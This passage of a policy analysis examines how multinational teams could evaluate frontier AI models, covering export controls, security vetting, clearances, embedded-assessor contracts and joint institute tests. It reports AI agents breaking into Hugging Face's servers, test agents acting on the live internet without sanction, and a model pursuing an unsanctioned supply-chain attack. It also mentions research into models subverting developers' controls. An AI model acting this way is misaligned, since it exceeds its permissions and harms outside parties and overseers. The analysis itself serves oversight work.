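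- **Management commitment:** a senior manager answers for the plan and can stop a test that breaches it.
- **Physical security:** the team reads weapons-related answers only in a room that other staff cannot enter.
- **Information security:** the system records every question and answer, and opens sensitive transcripts only to approved people.
- **Personnel screening:** the company checks each evaluator before giving access.
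- **Training:** evaluators learn to recognise an answer that may be controlled and whom to tell.
- **Self-evaluation:** the company audits its own logs and corrects what went wrong.

Information security needs the most adaptation. Other industries log who opened which file, but a model can generate controlled information that was never in a file. Just Security therefore recommends that AI companies log the prompts given to internal models and the models' outputs. Such logs might discourage misuse and would provide a record for any voluntary report to the government, but they can't undo a release of controlled information. The company also has to guard the logs, because they contain dangerous outputs.

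Just Security proposes matching the vetting of staff to the harm each person could do. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared with government lists of restricted people. Those who query unreleased models or run weapons and cyber evaluations would have their substantive contacts reviewed. The strictest checks would apply to the few who could move model weights or switch off a model's safeguards. These checks would draw on US government clearance criteria, such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability, and continue throughout the job.

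Under this scheme, nearly every evaluator would need at least the middle level. That seems reasonable for people who deliberately extract dangerous answers, but an evaluation team would bear more of the burden than the rest of the company. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access might need the highest level.

California law makes such checks harder. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that uses a third party's investigative report on a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, obtain written consent and let the candidate request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation concerned with economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. However, the law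 has a good purpose, since candidates need to see a report to correct mistakes in it.

The federal government may offer a way around the problem. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from early June 2026, directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with personnel vetting. The government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation on access. Just Security also suggests that Congress could override the state's procedures for a few defined roles.

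If an American agency decides in secret which foreign evaluators can join a multinational team, their home governments may suspect it of rejecting the most inquisitive ones. The partner governments would at least need to agree on the grounds for rejection and on who can propose a replacement.

### An example: five evaluators in California

Suppose a company in California wants to know whether an unreleased model could help someone produce and weaponise a pathogen. Its team consists of a US citizen, a permanent resident, and British, Indian and Chinese nationals on work visas. None of the three visa holders has ever held another citizenship, and the company has not yet applied for any licence. The table shows what each team member may do if the model's answer contains controlled information that is not public.

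| Evaluator | Answer controlled under the EAR | Answer controlled under ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | May read it | May read it |
| Permanent resident | May read it | May read it |
| British national | May read certain biological technology without a licence | Needs State Department authorisation first |
| Indian national | Probably the same, as India joined the Australia Group in 2018 | Needs State Department authorisation first |
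| Chinese national | Needs an individual licence first | Should expect a refusal |

The company cannot always know in advance which column an answer belongs in. For a test about weaponisation it would have to plan for ITAR, so at the start only the citizen and the permanent resident could safely read the raw answers. They would also have to be careful what they said to foreign colleagues, because even an informal discussion of how the model could help weaponise anthrax could count as an export.

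The other three could still write questions from published material and build the software that runs the test. They could also analyse the scores once one of the two US persons had checked that the scores revealed nothing controlled. The British and Indian evaluators could join the reading once the State Department had authorised each of them. A first authorisation can take a month or more, while companies often finish an evaluation within weeks. But both agencies can approve repeated transfers to named people over several years, so a company that applied well ahead would face the delay only once.

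The Chinese evaluator's position depends much more on the subject of the test. For technology under the EAR, the company could apply for a licence for that individual. The application requires a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk of diversion. The evaluator would have to stay away from the controlled work until the decision, and approval might require safeguards from the company's control plan. According to Just Security, companies would probably have to exclude Chinese nationals entirely from work designed to draw out weapons-related answers, but probably not from the model in general, so the same person could test its coding or honesty.

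Even American evaluators face some legal uncertainty. The EAR forbid US persons to support activities that may assist the development of biological weapons, anywhere in the world. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a good-faith safety test is not such an activity, but they want the Commerce Department to confirm it.

If the US government supplied classified questions for the test, the citizen would be the only one of the five who could see them, and only after getting a clearance. The permanent resident counts as a US person under export law, but US security clearances are normally for citizens.

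These rules undercut the main benefit that a team drawn from rival countries could offer. The evaluator most likely to reassure Beijing has the least access to the raw answers under US law, and a member who sees only the final summary cannot prevent a false report. A sealed computing environment that released only a score would ease the problem, because nobody on the team would read the answers. The export obstacle is much smaller for tests of honesty or of a model's ability to notice that it is being tested, so a US-Chinese team looks more feasible for those tests.

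### Whom the public evaluation bodies hire

Britain, the United States and the European Union have different nationality rules for these teams. In November 2026, UK AISI's *Careers* page listed technical posts as open to almost all nationalities, with visa sponsorship. Applicants for other posts must meet the civil service's nationality requirements, for instance through Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status. A Brazilian engineer could therefore test frontier models at the institute but might not qualify for a policy post.

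Vetting requirements narrow this openness for some posts. The advertisement for UK AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, which closed on 30 September 2026, invites applicants of any nationality. They must meet the baseline personnel security standard (the basic pre-employment check), and the institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check. *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio*, a May 2026 advertisement, reserves the post for UK nationals, including dual nationals, and requires Security Check (SC) clearance. *Expression of Interest*, a July notice for the same chemical and biological team, requires Developed Vetting (DV), a more demanding clearance, for appointment. An earlier UK AISI advertisement, *Research Scientist*, describes DV as largely restricted to UK nationals and expressly overrides the institute's general policy on nationality.

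Residence rules can exclude people whom the nationality rule admits. According to the careers page, the counter-terrorist check and SC usually require two or more years of recent UK residence, and DV requires ten or more. The May advertisement requires five years for an SC post, so applicants can't rely on the general figure. An evaluator who has just moved to the UK could join the red team but would probably have to wait years for more sensitive work.

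Britain's nationality restrictions depend more on the team someone joins than on the kind of information they handle. The red team, whose members can be of any nationality, tests safeguards against dangerous uses, and an American-led red team got the anthrax recipe out of a chatbot. Some of the red team's members may well hold higher clearances than the job advertisement requires. Still, the British arrangement suggests that a government can let foreign nationals attack a model's safeguards while reserving the closest work on chemical and biological weapons for its own citizens.

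CAISI's rule is simpler. NIST generally requires US citizenship for federal appointments, and its notice for an AI research scientist to evaluate models, *Apply on USAJobs*, includes that requirement. For a post on the cyber abilities of AI models, NIST requires applicants to hold a current TS/SCI clearance, which gives access to top-secret information and specially restricted intelligence. This excludes most American AI researchers too. CAISI gets people who can start classified work at once, but it must recruit them from a much smaller group.

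A foreign national might join as a guest researcher, an arrangement that NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions alongside federal hiring. Elsewhere in NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory has research associate posts for which NIST prefers citizens but considers others. A university or contractor pays these associates, who can work alongside federal staff without being federal employees, much like secondees.

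That route narrowed in 2026. Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026) described a new limit on how long foreign researchers could stay. Previously, doctoral students had been able to stay until they finished their degrees. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) objected that NIST had not clearly explained the policy to Congress or its own scientists, and demanded that NIST stop it until Congress could consider the matter. The accounts of the cap come from physics laboratories, so they don't show whether CAISI has had any foreign guests, or how many. The cap would leave room for a one-year secondment, but a permanent mixed team that relied on guests would have to replace them every three years.

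The EU AI Office is by law a permanent multinational team. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) announced about 40 possible contract posts for 2027, subject to the budget, to strengthen enforcement of the AI Act. Technology specialists hired for these posts may evaluate models, and the office is looking for people who know about red-teaming, cyber threats, weapons risks and loss of control. Applicants must be citizens of an EU member state. They must also know one official EU language thoroughly and a second well enough for the job. The eligibility conditions include character references but no security clearance.

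An Estonian and a Spaniard can therefore join on equal terms, but a British evaluator with ten years' experience cannot apply. The rule doesn't guarantee a balance of nationalities within the team. The European Commission (2026) encourages applicants from 14 countries with too few nationals on its staff, including Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, but it recruits on merit and doesn't reserve posts for any nationality. Contracts last one year at first and at most six years in total, which limits how much experience the office can keep.

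The scientific panel that advises the office has stricter nationality rules. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the panel has at most 60 independent experts. It must include one to three nationals of each EU member state and of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, if suitable people apply and the panel still covers the necessary fields. At least four-fifths of the experts must come from these 30 countries, so a full panel could have up to 12 members from elsewhere. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026.

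The regulation also allows the Commission to appoint a panel member to carry out an evaluation on its behalf, so an American could in principle test a model for the EU without being eligible for a job in the AI Office. But the Commission may take security concerns into account when it assigns tasks. Experts may not work for an AI provider, and they serve in a personal capacity, so an American member would not represent the US government.

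The cap of three also limits the influence of any one of the 30 countries. A request for the AI Office to obtain information from a developer needs the support of at least a third of the panel, or 20 people when the panel is full. France or Germany, for example, could supply at most three of them. The regulation sets no individual cap for countries outside the 30, only the joint limit of one-fifth. Only the experts working on the task receive the information the office obtains. The panel is a useful precedent for mixed staffing because it combines a nationality quota with limits on access to information.

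### When one government accepts another's clearance

A Canadian official seconded to London would not have the British residence record that UK vetting normally requires. Governments with a security agreement can solve this by recognising each other's clearances. The home government confirms its official's clearance level, and the host lets the official see information at the equivalent level during the visit or posting, without repeating the investigation.

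The EU uses this principle within its own institutions. When a Commission official needs access to information classified as confidential or higher, a member state issues the clearance and the Commission relies on it to authorise access. The Commission can trust the vetting of 27 governments because they share rules on classified information. A group of governments that had only just formed an evaluation team would not have such shared rules.

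A visitor whose clearance is recognised is eligible to see material at that level, but the host still decides whether the visitor needs it for the task (the need-to-know rule). A Canadian who came to London to test cyber abilities would not be entitled to the results of a chemical weapons test. The rule is sensible security, but a host could also use it to justify withholding an awkward finding. A staffing agreement would therefore have to list in advance what each visitor needs to see.

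US officials mark some intelligence NOFORN, which means that it may not be released to foreign nationals, whatever their clearance. If the American members of a US-British team used such a document to choose test questions or to decide which score counted as dangerous, their British colleagues could check the calculation but not the reasons for those choices. The office that controls the document would have to approve removing the marking or preparing a version that the partners may read.

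In the United States, Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, reserves security clearances for citizens but allows foreign employees with special expertise limited access to classified information for a specific project. They may see only what the United States could release to their own country, and investigators must be able to examine the previous ten years of their lives. An outstanding British biologist could therefore be admitted for one evaluation, but someone who had spent those years in a country that refuses to answer US investigators' questions would probably not be.

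Under ITAR, a dual national's access to technical data can depend on where they receive it. For example, if the State Department had approved UK AISI to receive unclassified technical data, section 126.18 might allow a British-Iranian chemist who works there to read it in London because the chemist holds British DV clearance. On a visit to a company in California, the same chemist would count as both British and Iranian under ITAR and would need an authorisation despite the clearance.

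Mutual recognition of security clearances works best among allies, who gain the least additional trust from a mixed team. The United States and China have no agreement to recognize each other's clearances. A Chinese clearance would probably count against an evaluator in the United States, since it shows that the Chinese state trusts the holder.

### Espionage and the cost in talent

The case for excluding foreign nationals is strongest where one person can do great harm quickly. An evaluator may work with a model whose safeguards the developer has removed, read answers that would help build a weapon, or have access to weights that fit on portable storage. A foreign intelligence service can also pressure an honest person through relatives in their home country. Citizenship is easy to check, but screening for foreign contacts may miss this pressure because it depends partly on what the person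 discloses and partly on records in a country that will not share them.

An insider at a leading AI developer can take valuable secrets despite the company's precautions. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Ding was not an evaluator, and one case is not enough to tell how common such theft is.

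NIST gave security as one reason for its new policy. A spokesperson told Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) that the changes should ensure that its foreign associates support the institute's mission and minimise "risk to the nation". NIST already had a more selective tool in its risk matrix, which was updated in 2025. According to Boulder Reporting Lab, the matrix treats research or affiliations with universities or military bodies in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran, as high-risk indicators. A three-year cap for everyone also removes people without such ties, and it still allows a spy to work at NIST for up to three years.

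According to the scientists affected, the cap caused harm early on. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* quotes an outside collaborator who knew of group leaders losing eight or more people. One source in Boulder said that foreigners made up more than half of the students and postdoctoral researchers in their group. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) relays estimates by NIST researchers that several hundred people at the two campuses, out of some 7,500 employees and associates, are not US citizens. The losses would therefore be small for NIST as a whole but severe for certain groups. Most of these accounts are anonymous, and they describe what people feared or planned in the first months.

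AI research in the United States depends even more on people from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that, as of July 2023, roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were born or educated abroad. It also cites figures from MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, on authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences. Of these authors, 38% had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier, and 72% of those educated in China worked at US institutions.

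These figures do not measure how many people an exclusion would affect. Someone born in Beijing may be a US citizen or permanent resident, and an American may have studied abroad. Export law would treat neither as a foreign person. The figures also cover AI researchers in general, while a weapons evaluation needs biologists, chemists and security specialists as well. Companies do not publish the nationalities of their evaluators, so nobody outside can calculate how many they would lose.

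If a company limits a biological test to US persons, it may miss a danger that a foreign specialist would have recognised. Bloomfield and colleagues say that many of the world's top biosecurity experts are nationals of countries such as Canada, Britain and the EU member states. They point to a paper in *Science*, by experts at American, Swiss and British institutions, that exposed weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders and helped to fix them. No one has measured this security risk by running the same test with and without the foreign experts.

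Banning foreign nationals throughout the company would do far more harm than restricting a few posts. Someone who writes scoring software or tests a model's honesty has little reason to see instructions for making a weapon or to handle the model's weights, so excluding them would add little security. The few who do need such access can cause a disaster, and a company may reasonably reject a good candidate whose background it can't check. For nationals of allied countries, advance authorisations and screening for contacts seem better than exclusion, because their governments can confirm much of what an American investigator would want to know.

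## Agreements on what evaluators may share and to whom they answer

An evaluator with the clearance and export licence to read a model's answer may still not be allowed to tell anyone about it. That permission depends on agreements between governments and on contracts with the developer. Most published terms cover teams from a single organisation, but they show what a mixed team would have to agree on before starting work.

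### Originator control in practice

Some findings are dangerous enough to justify originator control, the rule that recipients may pass information on only with the supplier's consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two weaknesses that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach and to pose as the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. Anyone who learned the details before OpenAI fixed the product could have copied the attack.

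Suppose UK AISI finds a similar flaw in an American company's unreleased model, and the Canadian government asks to see the report. The request might go as follows:

1. The British team works out where each part of the report came from. The description of the model came from the company, some of the test questions came from a US agency, and the analysis is British.
2. Britain asks the company to release its part, because the company supplied it in confidence.
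3. Britain asks the US agency to release the questions. If the agency refuses, the British team writes a version without them.
4. Canada receives that version through a channel approved for its level of classification, marked to say that Canada may not pass it on.
5. If Japan then asks Canada for a copy, Canada has to ask London, and London has to ask the company and Washington again.

Any supplier can delay the report, and a supplier can refuse for a bad reason as easily as for a good one. A Canadian official who receives a report with gaps can't tell whether the missing material is secret or just embarrassing.

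A Canadian on loan to the British team might have read the full report but could not simply brief the Canadian government, because the loan doesn't make that government an approved recipient. This weakens the main argument for mixed staffing, which assumes that a government with doubts can ask its own national what happened.

The parties could reduce the problem by agreeing before the test on a few questions that a foreign member may always answer. For example, the member could tell the home government whether they saw the raw results, whether the report matches those results and whether anyone blocked a test. The answers would reveal little about how the model works, but a company might still object because an unfavorable answer would reveal that something was wrong. Favorable answers without supporting detail would also be less useful to the government than a full account.

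### What governments have promised each other

Britain and the United States made the first such agreement in April 2024. UK AISI summarises it as an agreement to test models jointly, share research insights and model access, and "enable expert talent transfers". The summary does not name anyone who moved.

The status of the 2024 memorandum is unclear. The two institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before the end of that year. The British institute's blog lists no later tests by the two institutes alone and no staff transfers. This is weak evidence that cooperation stopped, because the blog also omits the Canadian partnership of October 2026. Both institutes were still working with OpenAI in September 2025, each under its own voluntary agreement with the company. If the two governments still share model access, they need the company's consent as well as each other's.

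The British-Canadian partnership of 13 October 2026, which builds on an agreement from May 2024, commits the two governments to exchange information regularly but only to explore exchanging staff. They "will enhance" their arrangements for sharing information, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", and their technical cooperation will include "establishing regular exchanges" on AI capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. On staffing, the Cabinet Office announcement includes only "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities". It gives no number of posts, start date or terms of employment, and it is uncertain whether anyone has yet moved between the two institutes under either agreement.

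Five Eyes channels would help with the fourth step of the example, because Britain and Canada already have secure ways to send each other classified reports. The second and third steps would still require consent, because a company that lent its model to the British government under a confidentiality agreement has not agreed to share its secrets with all five governments.

Britain's other partnerships are less like a mixed team. An agreement with Australia in May 2026 covers best practice in evaluation and the sharing of research findings, and a joint statement with Germany in June covers collaboration on safety and security. The institute's summaries of the two don't mention staff exchanges.

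### OpenAI's terms for outside assessors

Contracts between developers and evaluators are more detailed. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organisations whose staff would work inside the company. Apollo Research and METR are among the best-known independent evaluators, Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. All four pilots concern alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and safeguards against alignment failures.

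| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with agreed models, data and staff contacts | Two reports, after redaction |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers on site with Goodfire's own analysis software | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
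| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on trial and reward | Samples of the model at several stages, with test and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | A report, after redaction, with no results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* contains the fullest set of terms. OpenAI must review and approve each person Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, although OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may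 tell the public what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce names no government among the recipients. If a British official joined such a team, the British government would presumably learn no more than the public does, unless OpenAI agreed otherwise.

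Apollo Research accepted similar limits. OpenAI may withhold information for technical or security reasons, or to protect intellectual property, but UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the company agreed not to conceal data merely because they might be unfavourable. OpenAI also selects the employees whom the assessors may interview, and Apollo can suggest names. If an employee not on the list approaches an assessor, the assessor must tell OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance.

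Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell the assessors only if OpenAI formally confirms it (attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and the logs are outside the agreed access, Apollo can't publish the claim. It can publish the fact that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions, according to the terms quoted by the newsletter thezvi.

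Attestation has a legitimate use, since an engineer may be wrong or may describe a system that the company has since replaced. But it also gives OpenAI control over testimony, much as originator control gives a government control over a document. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the organisation's right to explain such conditions "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot. Each member of a mixed team would need the same right. If a host government removed the evidence behind a finding, the foreign members could at least tell their own governments that something was missing.

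### The pledge and the terms

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators and give them employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge for his company.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions:

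- The evaluators are independent. The company does not own or govern their organisation, has no other significant business with it and offers no payment that depends on the findings.
- The company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of its employees.
- Evaluators can speak freely to the company's board and publish their evidence. The redaction process has a time limit and may protect only a few interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
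- Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unwelcome finding.
- Evaluators have the access of highly privileged employees, including frank one-to-one conversations with staff.

OpenAI's pilots meet some of these conditions. The company chose four organisations with different specialities. One of them, Transluce, takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and a place to work, and can take concerns directly to the safety committee of OpenAI's board. But none of the pilots meets the last condition. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

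Critics were quick to point out the limits of OpenAI's pilot assessments. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. thezvi welcomes the pilots as a first step but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is a large part of oversight.

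OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, described the access as "deep" and said it covered the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review. This explains the gap, but the gap remains. The assessors had wanted more access. In September, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, but seven weeks later it accepted much less.

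It probably had little choice. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who says that the companies "have all the bargaining power". NPR also reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such work, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

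Short deadlines are another obstacle for multinational teams. If a first export authorisation takes a month, a foreign biologist without one can't join a four-day test. An evaluation body that wants foreign experts would have to clear them long before it knows which model they will test.

In mid-September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would embed evaluators with employee-like access, which is closer to the Forum's last condition than anything OpenAI has offered. But Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in large companies. NPR found that neither firm addressed this possible conflict of interest in its press release. Accenture would probably not qualify as independent under the Forum's first condition. OpenAI offers narrower access, but to organisations that mostly have less of a commercial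 interest.

Neither the Forum's letter nor Transluce's terms mention nationality or foreign offices, and the reported terms for the other three assessors and Accenture contain no rule about either. The Forum's call for "differing viewpoints" concerns expertise and organisations, so four teams made up entirely of Americans could satisfy it.

Nationality may still matter in practice. OpenAI can reject an individual on security grounds, and the work takes place on its premises, where US export law applies to every foreign person present. Apollo was founded in London, so some of its evaluators could easily be foreign nationals. Tests for deception raise fewer export problems than weapons tests, but OpenAI's source code and training data are valuable trade secrets, and a cautious company might prefer to show them only to people whose backgrounds are easy to check.

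### Two employers and one report

A seconded evaluator answers to two organizations. If a Canadian official went to UK AISI, the Canadian government would normally continue to pay the salary and would be the only one able to dismiss the official. The British institute would assign the daily work and decide which rooms and files the official could access. It could also stop the work by ending the posting or withdrawing access. The British-Canadian announcement doesn't settle any of these matters.

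Suppose the British head of the team wants to report that a model is safe, but the Canadian member thinks the team stopped testing too early. If the institute published the finding under its own name, nobody outside would know of the disagreement. It could instead ask every member to sign, but a missing signature would show only that someone disagreed, not why. It might be better to attach a short written dissent to the report, open to the same redactions as the rest. The Forum's second condition supports this approach, since it would let evaluators publish how their conclusions differ.

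The Canadian would also need someone to turn to if the team leader refused to attach the dissent. At OpenAI, Transluce first raises a disagreement with its contact at the company, then with executives and the safety committee. A mixed government team could have a similar route, from the team leader to the head of the host institute and then to a named official in each government. Each of these officials would need permission to read the disputed evidence, because originator control would otherwise keep the complaint from reaching someone who could act on it.

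Both governments could misuse their power over the secondee. Britain might send the Canadian home for an awkward dissent, and Canada might recall an official whose findings had upset an important ally. A fixed term, with written reasons for ending it early, would make either step more visible. The host still needs the power to suspend access at once if it suspects a leak, but the agreement could require both governments to review the suspension within, say, two weeks.

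Money can also influence an evaluator without any payment for a particular result. METR takes no fee from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. A secondee is in a similar position, because the posting depends on the host's goodwill and the next promotion depends on the home ministry's. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods usually delay a move between an evaluator and the organisation it has assessed. These periods are hard to apply to secondees, who are meant to return directly to an employer with an interest in what they learned.

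### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator depends on company employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI publicly defended its dismissal the previous week of three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

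OpenAI said its investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It added that the breach of trust went beyond what the three researchers had described and that their safety concerns played no part in the firings. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

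The researchers give a different account of the firings. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni thought OpenAI was implying that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter to the company's safety bodies, the researchers say Balesni removed sensitive details from material before he shared it.

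Outsiders can't tell which of these accounts is right, because an employer may have good reasons to keep evidence of a leak confidential, and an employer who had invented a leak could give the same reasons. Either way, the dismissals could discourage employees from talking to evaluators, because nobody who remains at the company knows exactly what the three did wrong. Their letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that "no one has to guess". According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. The November terms, which include lists of approved contacts, make the rules both clearer and stricter.

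Employees would take a greater risk in talking to a foreign evaluator. An engineer who says too much to an American non-profit may lose their job. If the evaluator is a foreign official, the engineer might also be investigated for an export violation or espionage. Employees would probably be more careful with a multinational team unless the company gave them written permission to answer the team's questions.

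Laws that protect people who report wrongdoing also tend to apply only within one country. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns prohibits retaliation against employees and confirms their right to report to government agencies, but all the agencies it names are American, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California Attorney General's office. The policy covers employees, so an embedded assessor would need equivalent protection in the contract. A British secondee would also want that contract to state whether reporting to the British government counts as a protected disclosure or as a leak.

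### When an evaluator's test affects outsiders

Evaluators can cause harm themselves. In July 2026, AI agents in UK AISI's own test runs took actions on the live internet that the institute had not sanctioned. On 23 October, UK AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software or a service to reach the people who rely on it.

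The institute called the episode "AISI's incident" and examined both the model's behaviour and the lessons for oversight. It deserves credit for this openness, but it was still investigating its own failure. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR investigate, though at first for only two days on site. A public body that asks developers to accept outside scrutiny could reasonably accept it after its own accident. A foreign member of the team could provide some of that scrutiny if they had not helped run the test.

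The incident involved a British public body and an American company's model, and an attack through shared software can reach computers in any country. If an agent in a British test damaged a hospital's server in Canada, the hospital might blame the institute for letting the agent reach the internet, or Anthropic for the model's behavior. It could sue Anthropic in the ordinary way. California's attorney general has already sued OpenAI and, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A claim against the British government in a Canadian court would be harder, because states have some immunity from each other's courts.

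If a secondee had set up the test, a second employer would be involved. English courts look mainly at who controlled a borrowed worker's actions, and they can hold both employers responsible. The two governments could avoid a long dispute by agreeing beforehand that the host compensates outsiders for accidents in its tests, whoever ran them. The home government would then pay only if its official had deliberately ignored instructions. It seems right for the host to pay, since it chooses the test environment and can disconnect it.

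The hospital would need a warning more urgently than money. It would have to know within hours which of its systems the agent had reached, but the logs might contain the company's secrets or classified test questions, and under originator control Britain would then need consent before sharing them. A staffing agreement should therefore give the team standing permission to tell victims what they need to know to repair their systems. It should also name one person to warn them, because members of a team from five countries could otherwise each assume that a colleague had already done so.

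## Results of joint tests by national institutes

Since late 2024, national institutes have run several joint tests, with each institute keeping its own staff. These tests are the closest thing to direct observation of what happens when evaluators from different countries examine the same model. The institutes mainly wanted to improve their methods, so the scores are little help in judging whether any model is safe. They are more useful as evidence about interoperability, because two competent teams with no reason to deceive each other often got different results.

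### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, which anyone could download. Their experts met every week and recorded the settings they chose, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They used benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes unanswerable questions to check whether the model invents answers. Both were probably already too easy for the models of the time, but the aim was to try out the procedure.

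| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it gives.

In the mathematics test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, yet their first results were 6.5 points apart. The teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in how long the model's reasoning could be and in how the software extracted the final answer. A program that accepts only a bare number, for instance, might mark "42 apples" as wrong.

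The gap in the reading test came from deliberate choices about prompting. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, while the American team asked it to reason and spent extra time refining the prompt. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one. Both scores are valid, because the British score is closer to what a casual user would get and the American score is closer to the model's best performance. But a government that saw only the two numbers might suspect one of the teams of bias.

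The teams found the Singaporean error because they could see each other's logs. A foreign official who had received only the final score could not have found it.

### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes tests of two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The members produced 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. Singapore ran the prompts in every language, and another AI model graded the replies. Speakers of each language then checked the replies and the grades.

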